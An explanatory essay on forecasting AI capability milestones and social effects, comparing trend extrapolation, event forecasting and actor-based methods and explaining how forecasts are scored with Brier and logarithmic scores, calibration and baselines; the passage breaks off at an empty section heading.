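# Forecasting AI milestones and their social effects: trends, dated events and actors' bargaining power, and how each has scored

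## Capability milestones, social effects and three ways to forecast them

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do by a given date and how they will change work, politics and daily life. Officials use these estimates to plan policy, investors to decide what to fund, and laboratories to set research agendas.

Forecasters mostly work in one of three ways. In trend extrapolation, they fit a curve to past measurements and extend it to a future date. In event forecasting, they state the probability that a precisely described event will happen by a given date. In actor-based forecasting, they predict a decision from what each party wants, how much it cares and how much power it has. The best-known forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, but most of the recent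 forecasts that can already be checked are about smaller things, such as a test score or a year's revenue.

### Four kinds of target

Some forecasts concern a measured level, usually a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks marked in a fixed way. In late 2024 the website AI Digest opened a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares their forecasts with what happened. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, the median forecast for the best score was 88%, and the actual best score was 80.9%.

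A dated event either happens by a deadline or does not. Many such events are capability milestones, in which an AI system reaches a stated level of performance. The same survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from its models from "medium" to "high" by the end of 2025. The median respondent gave this a 30% chance, and it happened. Resolving such a question means ruling on the outcome under criteria fixed in advance, which sometimes becomes impossible. A parallel question about the risk from AI persuasion was never resolved because OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025.

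Measures of AI's social effects include revenue, employment and public concern. AI Digest asked for forecasts of the combined annualised revenue (current revenue scaled to a full year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and of the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem.

The last kind of target is a decision, such as a model release, a law or a pause in development. In June 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require outside audits of leading AI developers and bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, rates the bill highly but doubts it will pass. It bases this forecast on the actors' positions, since House Democrats did not want to give Republicans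 a win before the midterm elections and the Republican leadership was reportedly sceptical too.

Loose wording makes a forecast of any of these targets hard to grade. The *State of AI Report* (2026) grades its own past predictions, including one that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on "a major leaderboard". It counts this as a hit because the Chinese model Kimi K3 took first place on one web-development ranking in July 2026, but notes that the model did not lead overall. A reader who took the prediction to mean an overall lead would have graded it a miss.

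### One question put to each method

A forecaster might ask whether Anthropic will publicly release, by the end of 2027, a model with an 80% task horizon above eight hours. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, devised the task horizon, which is the length of task that a system completes half the time. Length is measured by the time a skilled human needs for the task. The 80% horizon is the length at which the system succeeds 80% of the time.

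Someone extending a trend needs a starting level and a growth rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the longest 80% horizon as 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. For the growth rate, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, cite a doubling time of about seven months for the 50% horizon between 2019 and 2025. If the 80% horizon grows at the same pace, the sum is short:

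- from 1.5 hours to 8 hours is log₂(8 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 2.4 doublings
- 2.4 doublings at seven months each take about 17 months, which leads to September 2027.

On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Starting from that point, eight hours is 1.4 doublings away, which moves the forecast date to late February 2027. The date is sensitive to the choice of starting point, and a careful forecaster would fit a curve to all the points instead of starting from the latest one.

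The calculation uses only past measurements. It leaves out anything that might change the trend, and such changes do occur. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, gives the example of adding large numbers, at which models improved sharply once users prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how common such jumps are. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which some of them appeared as smooth improvement under a finer scoring measure. The calculation also leaves out whether Anthropic would release the model.

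Event forecasting means asking people for a probability or a date. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a closely related question: when will an AI model achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more? The median expert gave even odds that this would happen in 2030 or earlier. The median superforecaster, a person with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. All three dates are later than simply extending the trend would give. The great advantage of this method is that respondents can consider anything they know, including the trend, the supply of chips and the chance of regulation. But unless they also write down their reasons, nobody can tell which of these considerations affected their answers. The forecast also applies only to the question as worded, and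 the panel's question did not require a public release.

An actor-based forecaster starts with the release decision. Anthropic wants customers and has rivals, but it has also said that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. The US government has set up a voluntary scheme to evaluate frontier models and get early access to them. The same issue of Transformer reports both the statement and the scheme. The forecaster estimates what each party wants, how much priority it gives the decision and how much power it has, then judges the likely outcome or calculates it with a bargaining model. This method does not forecast whether a model can reach eight hours.

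Whether a system will be released publicly is a separate and serious source of uncertainty. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 AI researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they are right, a forecaster could predict a capability correctly and still be wrong about its public release.

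The relation between the methods is easiest to see as a product:

P(public release above the score by the date) = P(a model reaches the score in time) × P(public release in time, given that it does)

If, to use invented numbers, a model has a 90% chance of reaching the score and a 60% chance of being released once it does, the chance of both is 54%. A trend helps estimate the chance of reaching the score, and an analysis of the actors helps estimate the chance of release. An event forecaster may estimate the 54% directly. The chance of release has to be conditional on reaching the score, because a developer may be reluctant to release a model that capable, or a government may be reluctant to allow it.

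### From capability to social effect

Release is one step in a longer process, which Sarma and colleagues divide into three stages. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that built the system. Companies then deploy it in widely used products and workflows. Later, it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, labour markets or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour before 2045 may therefore both be right.

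History is a poor guide to how long social effects take to follow a capability milestone. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. ChatGPT, by contrast, reached 100 million users within two months. But sign-ups are a limited measure of how much people use a tool, and users may misjudge how much it helps them. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to do their work with early-2025 AI tools than without them, yet believed the tools had sped them up by 20%. The tools have changed a great deal since then, so the 19% figure is not a reliable estimate for current ones. The developers' misjudgment is still a reason to be cautious about self-reported gains.

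Forecasters in the AI Digest survey predicted AI capabilities more accurately than revenue or public concern about technology. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks where a score of 1 is the level of a human expert, the median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They were less accurate on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%. They expected the three companies' combined revenue to be $16 billion, and it was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's top problem, and about 0.6% did.

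These last two errors are in opposite directions. If the respondents had simply assumed that society reacts to AI faster than it does, they would have overestimated both quantities. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who participated, reports on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Each social quantity seems to need its own forecast, rather than a standard delay added to a capability date.

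It is less clear which link people disagree about most. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American adults and the staff of Anthropic, which published the study. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle four-fifths or more of the work they do now, while only 5% of American workers thought this about their own jobs. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. This association was about equally strong in each group, which suggests that the two groups disagree mainly about how capable AI will be.

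In a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, by contrast, people given the same assumptions about AI capability still disagreed about its effect. Klement reports in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, an investor's newsletter, that the study gave economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public the same three scenarios of AI progress. Even in the rapid scenario, only the AI industry insiders expected economic growth above 4% a year.

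Some forecasters avoid the confusion by forecasting capabilities and social effects separately. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2034, and a 50% chance that AI will take less than ten years to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing half of them.

### How far the definition moves the date

The clearest evidence that forecasts depend on how a milestone is defined comes from a single survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. Some gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), the point at which machines working without human help could do every task better than people and at lower cost. Others gave dates for "full automation of labour", when machines could do the same for every occupation.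 The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

Both definitions covered feasibility and excluded adoption, so slow deployment should not explain the 69 years between the answers. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so logically there should be hardly any gap. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes it, but they point out that the occupation question came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have led respondents to think differently.

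The gap persisted in the newest round of the same survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which was fielded in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for all occupations.

The form of the question affects forecasts even when the definition stays the same. In 2023, respondents asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving put it 17 years away, while those asked for the probability of HLMI by fixed years put it 34 years away.

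Comparing surveys is even harder, because different authors use the same term for different things. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom had also asked experts about "high-level machine intelligence", but their definition was less demanding (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

| Forecast | What has to be true | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, experts, 2012–13 | Machines can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
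| Grace and colleagues, researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that a system on sale beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
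| Astral Codex Ten, one writer | AI is intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |

The two HLMI surveys, taken about a decade apart, produced similar dates, but the 2023 respondents were forecasting a much harder achievement, so expert opinion changed more than the dates suggest. The 2050 in the table is a median date that assumes the event happens before 2100. The median expert on that panel gave that an 80% chance, so the two medians together imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. The definition of the event also requires a product on sale at a limited cost, so the forecast depends on a release decision and a price as well as on capability.

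Under a loose enough definition, AGI already exists. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that performs a broad range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of them thought such a system existed. The sample is small, and the figure mainly shows why any AGI date should be quoted with its definition.

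### Forecasts that have not come due

None of the dates in the table has arrived, so nobody can yet tell which forecasts were good. Sarma and colleagues consider the lack of resolved forecasts one of the field's main weaknesses, because without them nobody can check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. The few early dates help very little. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, so even if that forecast is sound, HLMI will probably not arrive by then.

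Researchers can so far score only the recent AI forecasts with a short lead time, which is the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome. The AI Digest survey covered about a year. Todd (2026) looks back over 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts also underestimated it, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

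Success at this range may be weak evidence of who is right about the long run. Epoch AI compared survey respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later, and found no statistically significant difference in how well they had forecast 2025. A person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think AGI is decades away if they believe benchmarks capture only a small part of what AGI would require.

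There is little long-range evidence on forecasts of AI itself. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of past predictions, based on limited data, in which forecasters tended to place AGI roughly 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they were writing. The oldest of those dates passed long ago without AGI, which is a reason to distrust such predictions but little evidence about the methods in use now. Most of the long-range evidence comes from other fields. Forecasts of other technologies go back to the 1960s, and many have had decades to come true or fail. Actor-based forecasts have mostly been tested in politics and labour disputes. This evidence can show whether a method has ever worked over long periods or in hard negotiations, but applying it to AI assumes that AI development, and the companies and governments that steer it, behave enough like the earlier cases.

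## How forecasts are scored

Scoring a forecast means turning the forecast and its outcome into a number. The right method depends on the form of the forecast, because a probability, a revenue figure and a predicted compromise can be wrong in different ways. Probabilities are the hardest to judge one at a time. If a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance and it happens, that alone doesn't show a mistake, since such events should happen about three times in ten.

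### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability stated for question i, and oᵢ is its outcome. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

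The reason for squaring is that it makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q but states probability p. If the event happens, which the forecaster thinks has probability q, the squared error is (1 − p)². If it doesn't, the squared error is p². The score the forecaster should expect is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster's choice of p affects only (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q. Someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance of happening expects a score of 0.21 if they say 70%, 0.25 if they say 90% and 0.30 if they say 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if an honest probability gives the best expected score.

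Some natural-looking scoring rules are not proper, meaning that a forecaster can expect a better score by reporting a probability they don't believe. If the score were the distance between the probability and the outcome (0 or 1), with lower scores better, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a score of 0.42 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%.

### The logarithmic score

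The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, it is

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Lower is again better with the logarithmic score, and always saying 50% scores 0.69. A forecaster who believes q and states p expects a score of −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). The slope of this expression with respect to p is (1 − q)/(1 − p) − q/p, which is zero only when p equals q, where the expected score is lowest. Forecasters therefore expect their best score when they state what they believe, so the logarithmic score is also proper.

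The two rules differ most when a forecaster is nearly certain and wrong. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 1% chance, the Brier score for that question is 0.98 and the logarithmic score is 4.6. At 0.1%, the Brier score is only slightly higher, at 0.998, but the logarithmic score rises to 6.9. At 0%, the logarithmic score is infinite. The logarithmic score is useful where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters, as it does for rare disasters. The Brier score is easier to average over a long record because no single mistake can dominate the average.

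### Three questions about OpenAI's risk levels

The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025 included four yes-or-no questions about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under the 2023 version of this framework, OpenAI rated the risk from its models in four areas as low, medium, high or critical. The survey asked whether each rating would rise by one level. Epoch AI reports the median probabilities and the rulings, from which anyone can calculate the scores:

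| Risk area | Rise in question | Median probability | Ruling | Squared error | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Cancelled | – | – |

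Over the three resolved questions, the mean squared error is about 0.26 and the mean logarithmic score is 0.72. Both are slightly worse than always forecasting 50%, which would score 0.25 and 0.69.

Most of the error comes from the CBRN question. A model could meet OpenAI's criteria for "high" either by enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat or by giving someone with basic training enough help to create a known one. Many respondents doubted that models would come up with new kinds of threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they also wrongly doubted that models would give much help to non-experts.

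Three questions are far too few to show that the respondents lacked skill. If the CBRN rating had stayed at medium, the mean squared error would have been 0.12 instead of 0.26. Even if 60%, 30% and 65% were the true probabilities, a forecaster who gave them would have had about a 40% chance of scoring worse than 0.25, assuming the three outcomes were independent. The score is also for a set of medians, and possibly no individual respondent gave all three answers.

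### Calibration

To check a forecaster's calibration, a researcher groups the forecasts by probability and counts how many of the events in each group happened. About 70% of the events given a 70% chance should have happened.

Checking calibration requires many forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten independent events a 70% chance each, luck alone will typically put the share that happen about 14 percentage points above or below 70%. With a hundred events, the typical gap is still nearly 5 points.

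Forecasts can be well calibrated without being informative. Suppose half of 100 questions resolve Yes. A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. A second forecaster says 90% for half the questions and 10% for the rest. If 90% of the first group and 10% of the second resolve Yes, this forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has a better Brier score, 0.09. The second forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones, which calibration doesn't measure.

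The Brier score combines both qualities:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always stating the overall frequency, which is 0.5 here and gives a score of 0.25. Discrimination measures how far the frequency of Yes in each group of forecasts lies from the overall frequency. For the forecaster who says 90% and 10%, discrimination is (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16 and the calibration error is zero, so the Brier score is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. If that forecaster had the same information but overconfidently said 100% and 0%, the calibration error would be (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. The Brier score would rise only to 0.10, but the logarithmic score would be infinite.

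A forecaster can be well calibrated on precise, short-range questions and badly calibrated on vague, long-range ones. Sarma and colleagues contrast a question about whether an AI system will score above 90% on a standard exam by a given year with one about when AI will reach human-level general intelligence (AGI). They also note that there is no evidence on how much weight to give AI researchers' knowledge of the technology and superforecasters' skill at forecasting when predicting AGI.

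### Skill against a baseline

A score means little without a baseline, which is a simple forecast that a method should be able to beat. Researchers often express the comparison as a skill score:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one who only matches the baseline has 0, and one who does worse than the baseline has a negative skill. On the three OpenAI questions, the median forecasts have a skill of −0.03 against a baseline of always saying 50%. But someone could argue that the natural baseline is to expect ratings to stay where they are, with perhaps a 10% chance of each rise. That baseline scores 0.81, and against it the same forecasts have a skill of 0.68. Anyone comparing methods should therefore choose the baseline before the outcomes are known.

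A claim of "90% accuracy" can't be judged without a baseline. Suppose a model predicts whether each of 100 bills will become law this year, and five do. Predicting that every bill will fail would be right 95 times, so a model that is right 90 times does worse than that simple rule. If 50 of the bills had passed, the same rule would be right only 50 times, and 90 correct predictions would be impressive.

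### Quantities, compromises and choices

For quantities that can grow several-fold, such as revenue, the most useful measure is usually the ratio between the forecast and the result. The survey respondents' forecast for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was too low by a factor of 1.9. Their forecast for the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's top problem was too high by a factor of about 3.2 but by only 1.4 percentage points, so whether it looks close or poor depends on the measure.

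It also matters whether a forecast beats the assumption of no change. The survey gave respondents a starting revenue of $4.7 billion, and assuming it would stay there would have been wrong by a factor of 6.5. The respondents easily beat that, but on public concern they did worse than the no-change assumption. The share had averaged about 0.45% from March to December 2024, and repeating that figure would have been wrong by a factor of only 1.4.

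Forecasters who use bargaining models often place the possible outcomes of a dispute on a scale from 0 to 100, with the most extreme demands at the ends. They usually measure the absolute error in points, so a forecast of 60 and an outcome of 45 give an error of 15. If outcomes are spread evenly over the scale, always guessing 50 gives an average error of 25 points. The same guess is never off by more than 10 points if all outcomes fall between 40 and 60, so an average error of 12 would be poor in that case.

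The choice of endpoints also affects the measured error. Suppose two parties are bargaining over a tax rate between 20% and 30%, and a forecast misses the final rate by two percentage points. On a 100-point scale running from 20% to 30%, that is an error of 20 points. If an analyst instead runs the scale from 0% to 40%, even though nobody is asking for either rate, the same miss is an error of 5 points.

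Some studies ask people to choose which of several described decisions the parties will make, and score them by hit rate, the share of choices that were correct. With five options, random guessing is right 20% of the time, but adding options that nobody would take seriously lowers this figure without making the task harder. The hit rate also doesn't account for how confident people were. On the OpenAI questions, the median respondent leaned the right way on two of the three, a hit rate of 67%, but their Brier score was slightly worse than if they had always said 50%.

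Scores on these measures can't be converted into one another, so a Brier score of 0.20 can't be ranked against an average error of 12 points or a hit rate of 60%. Even two Brier scores are hard to compare if they come from different questions, because a forecaster who answers only easy questions will score close to 0. Skill scores help a little, but they depend on the strength of the baseline. Methods are best compared on the same questions, with all forecasts made before the outcomes are known. A bargaining model that predicts only "62 on the scale" can't be included in a comparison of Brier scores until its prediction is turned into probabilities, for example by using the size of the model's past errors.

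### What corrupts a score

Vague wording makes forecast errors hard to interpret. The survey's revenue question asked for annualised revenue, which respondents could have mistaken for total revenue over the year. Epoch AI checked the respondents' 33 written explanations and found that nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two clearly referred to the full year, and 22 were unclear. Epoch AI doubts that misunderstanding explains much of the error, since the survey gave respondents annualised figures as a starting point, but it can't rule it out.

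A grader who is or knows the forecaster can also distort a score, because ambiguous outcomes are easy to read generously. The *State of AI Report* had this problem when it graded its own prediction that a Chinese laboratory would top "a major leaderboard". It helps to fix the criteria in advance and to have someone who doesn't know who made the forecast judge the outcome.

Sometimes an interested party supplies the outcome used to score a forecast. The OpenAI questions were about ratings that OpenAI assigned to its own models, and some respondents thought the company would have a reason to understate the risk. Benchmarks can have similar problems. Sarma and colleagues report that the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. That tuning could have determined whether a forecast about the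 top of the leaderboard was right.

Choosing which predictions to count after the outcomes are known can make almost anyone look good. A person who answers 100 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin will get about 50 right, and can publish only those 50. A milder version is to go back through an old essay and decide which of its sentences were predictions. Readers can trust a record more if the forecaster published the full list of questions before any of them resolved.

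A forecasting record contains less evidence when its questions are correlated. OpenAI's ratings for cybersecurity and model autonomy both depend heavily on how well its models write code and use computers, so a forecaster who is wrong about one will often be wrong about the other. If the errors on any two of n questions have correlation r, the n questions carry about as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For example, three questions with a correlation of 0.5 carry about as much information as 1.5 independent questions.

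Scoring long-range forecasts before their deadlines can bias the results. If a forecaster answers many questions of the form "Will this happen by 2035?", most of those settled by 2028 will be ones where the event has already happened, since nearly all the others stay open until the deadline. Scoring only the settled questions therefore makes forecasters who gave high probabilities look better than they are, while counting every "not yet" as a No causes the opposite error. The fair approach is to wait until the deadline for all the questions or to set earlier deadlines from the start. For a detailed scenario, a grader can also compare the pace of events with the pace the scenario predicted.

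Forecasts of AGI have this problem in an extreme form, because AGI is a single event that may be decades away. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past predictions of AI's arrival, in which experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed. Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. If a warning persuades a government to prevent a disaster, the forecaster will get a bad score for it.

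Finally, scorers have to decide how to treat cancelled questions. The survey organisers left out the persuasion question because OpenAI had dropped that category. The question could arguably be resolved as No, since OpenAI never raised the rating to high. This would add a squared error of 0.16 and lower the mean to 0.23, which is better than always forecasting 50%. Leaving the question out is arguably fairer, because the rating might have risen if OpenAI had kept the category. With only four questions, this decision determines whether the respondents beat the 50% baseline.

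### Turning a loose claim into a question

In a March 2025 summary of its advice to the White House on AI policy, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It described these systems as able to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use any digital interface available to a person, work through complex tasks for hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory and factory equipment through digital connections. In the submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". A system that first appeared in November 2027 would fit the submission but not the summary, and the submission's "could" is compatible with almost any outcome.

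Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in late 2025, turns the claim into something that can fail. Greenblatt first translated "powerful AI" into work that AI systems would be able to do:

- all or virtually all of AI research and development, with progress at least as fast as human labour would achieve
- virtually all the remote scientific research and development at any given company or laboratory, in most relevant fields
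- the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

He didn't require there to be enough computing power to automate all this work everywhere at once. He read "early 2027" charitably as the first half of the year, so the prediction is clearly false if AI systems obviously can't do any of these things by the start of July 2027. Because Anthropic had used both "expect" and "could", he assumed it meant a probability of about 50%, while his own estimate was 6%.

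These choices make the claim much easier to score, but some problems remain. Greenblatt was a sceptic interpreting someone else's forecast, and he invited corrections in case he had misread it. His rule also doesn't cover the case where AI systems can automate AI research but not most office work. A company might also keep its best systems for internal use, so its employees could settle the question before the public could.

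Even a clear ruling would provide little evidence about which forecaster is better. If the prediction fails, the 50% chance of success that Greenblatt attributes to Anthropic gets a squared error of 0.25, and his own 6% gets 0.004. But failure is less than twice as likely under his forecast (94%) as under Anthropic's (50%), so it would be weak evidence, and Greenblatt himself warns against drawing much from one failed 50% forecast. Success would be much stronger evidence, because it is about eight times as likely under Anthropic's forecast as under his.

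Greenblatt worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to what should have happened along the way, to get some evidence earlier. In that scenario, research engineers at AI companies would be effectively 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost 3 times by June and about 5 times by September. By December, AI systems would have fully or almost fully automated research engineering. He himself expected a speed-up of about 1.75 times at the end of 2026. Anthropic never agreed to these markers, so a missed marker would count against Greenblatt's reconstruction of its view as well as against the prediction.

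Progress in 2026 was faster than Greenblatt had expected. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he wrote that he had badly underestimated AI systems' performance on long software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He raised his probability of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%.

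METR later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better successors) that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast by October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that share, so outsiders must rely heavily on METR's judgment. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

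METR's estimate can't be checked directly against Greenblatt's markers, because it is about the overall pace of AI progress and his markers are about the speed of engineers. He had estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. If that is roughly right, METR's central estimate is closer to the fast timeline he built for Anthropic than to his own timeline, but the low end of METR's range is not.

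As of mid-November 2026, the prediction was still open. A doubling of the pace of progress is well short of full automation, and even commentators who expect rapid progress give later dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research arrives at any point in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also seems to have moved the date. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws, which relate computing power to AI capability, held for "only a year or two longer". Counted from June, that means mid-2027 to mid-2028. A grader should score this as a new forecast and still hold the 2025 prediction to its original date.

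## Extending a measured trend

Trend extrapolation assumes that something that has been improving will keep improving at about the same rate. The forecaster needs to know how fast it has improved but not why. Researchers have tested the method on the costs of dozens of technologies, from transistors to beer, and AI forecasters now apply it to benchmark results.

### Fitting the line

The forecaster starts by choosing a measure that keeps the same meaning over time, such as the price of a solar panel per watt of capacity. If it changes by a constant percentage each year, its logarithm follows a straight line. The forecaster therefore takes the logarithm of each past measurement, plots it against the date and fits a line, usually by least squares, which makes the squared gaps between the points and the line as small as possible in total. With logarithms to base 2, the slope is the number of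 doublings per day, so dividing 1 by the slope gives the doubling time in days. Extending the line gives the forecast:

value = start × 2^(days ÷ doubling time)

A quantity that doubles every 207 days grows by a factor of 2^(365 ÷ 207), or about 3.4, in a year.

The error band around a forecast has to widen the further ahead it extends, because a small error in the growth rate compounds. METR (2026) estimated that the task horizon of the best models had doubled every 196 days between 2019 and late 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 162 to 223 days. That interval implies growth of 3.1 to 4.8 times over one year, but about 290 to 2,500 times over five. These ranges assume a constant growth rate, so they are too narrow if the rate changes.

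### Scores that can't pass 100%

An exponential can't describe a percentage score for long. If a model scores 20% one year and its successor scores 40% the next, constant doubling predicts 80% and then 160%. Forecasters usually fit an S-shaped logistic curve instead, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears the ceiling:

score = 100% ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t₀ is the date at which the score reaches 50%, and k sets how steep the curve is. The odds, score ÷ (100% − score), grow exponentially on this curve. In the example, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.67, a factor of 2.67. Multiplying the odds by the same factor each year gives a score of 64% in the third year and 83% in the fourth.

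Fitting a logistic curve works best when the ceiling is known. A test with faulty questions may have a real ceiling of about 95%, and a forecaster who assumes 100% will predict progress that can't happen. When a measure has no obvious ceiling, the early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR cites this problem and the lack of any sign that growth is slowing as reasons for fitting an exponential to task horizons.

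The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a study in which a Lotka–Volterra model, which lets technologies affect one another's growth, predicted past data better than both logistic curves and an exponential.

### Hindcasts of technology costs

In a hindcast, researchers give a method only the data from before some past date and compare its forecast with what followed. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues did this in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013) for 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy, each with 10 to 39 years of annual data. They included every technology they could find suitable data for. For each possible starting year, they fitted six proposed laws to the earlier data, forecast the cost in each later year, and recorded the error as the logarithm of the ratio between the forecast and actual costs.

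Moore's law, in its general form, holds that cost falls exponentially with time. Wright's law holds that cost falls as a power of cumulative production, so each doubling of the total units ever made cuts the cost by the same percentage. Of the laws compared, Wright's gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind.

The two laws performed alike because production tended to grow exponentially. If cost is proportional to x^(−w), where x is cumulative production, and x is proportional to e^(gt), then cost is proportional to e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law. Wright's law had a small advantage, but it is less useful to a forecaster than it looks, because the law predicts cost at a given level of production, and someone forecasting a date must first forecast production. A later hindcast, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws' errors nearly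 always had the same sign and a similar size, and that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate.

A more complicated formula can produce worse forecasts. One of the six laws, by the economist William Nordhaus, combined time and production. It fitted past data well but gave such erratic forecasts that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison.

They found that the square root of the logarithmic error grew linearly with lead time, by about 2.5% a year. For example, using data ending in 2009, they forecast that home solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The range widened from a factor of two either way at 11 years to about five at 21.

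### Why errors grow

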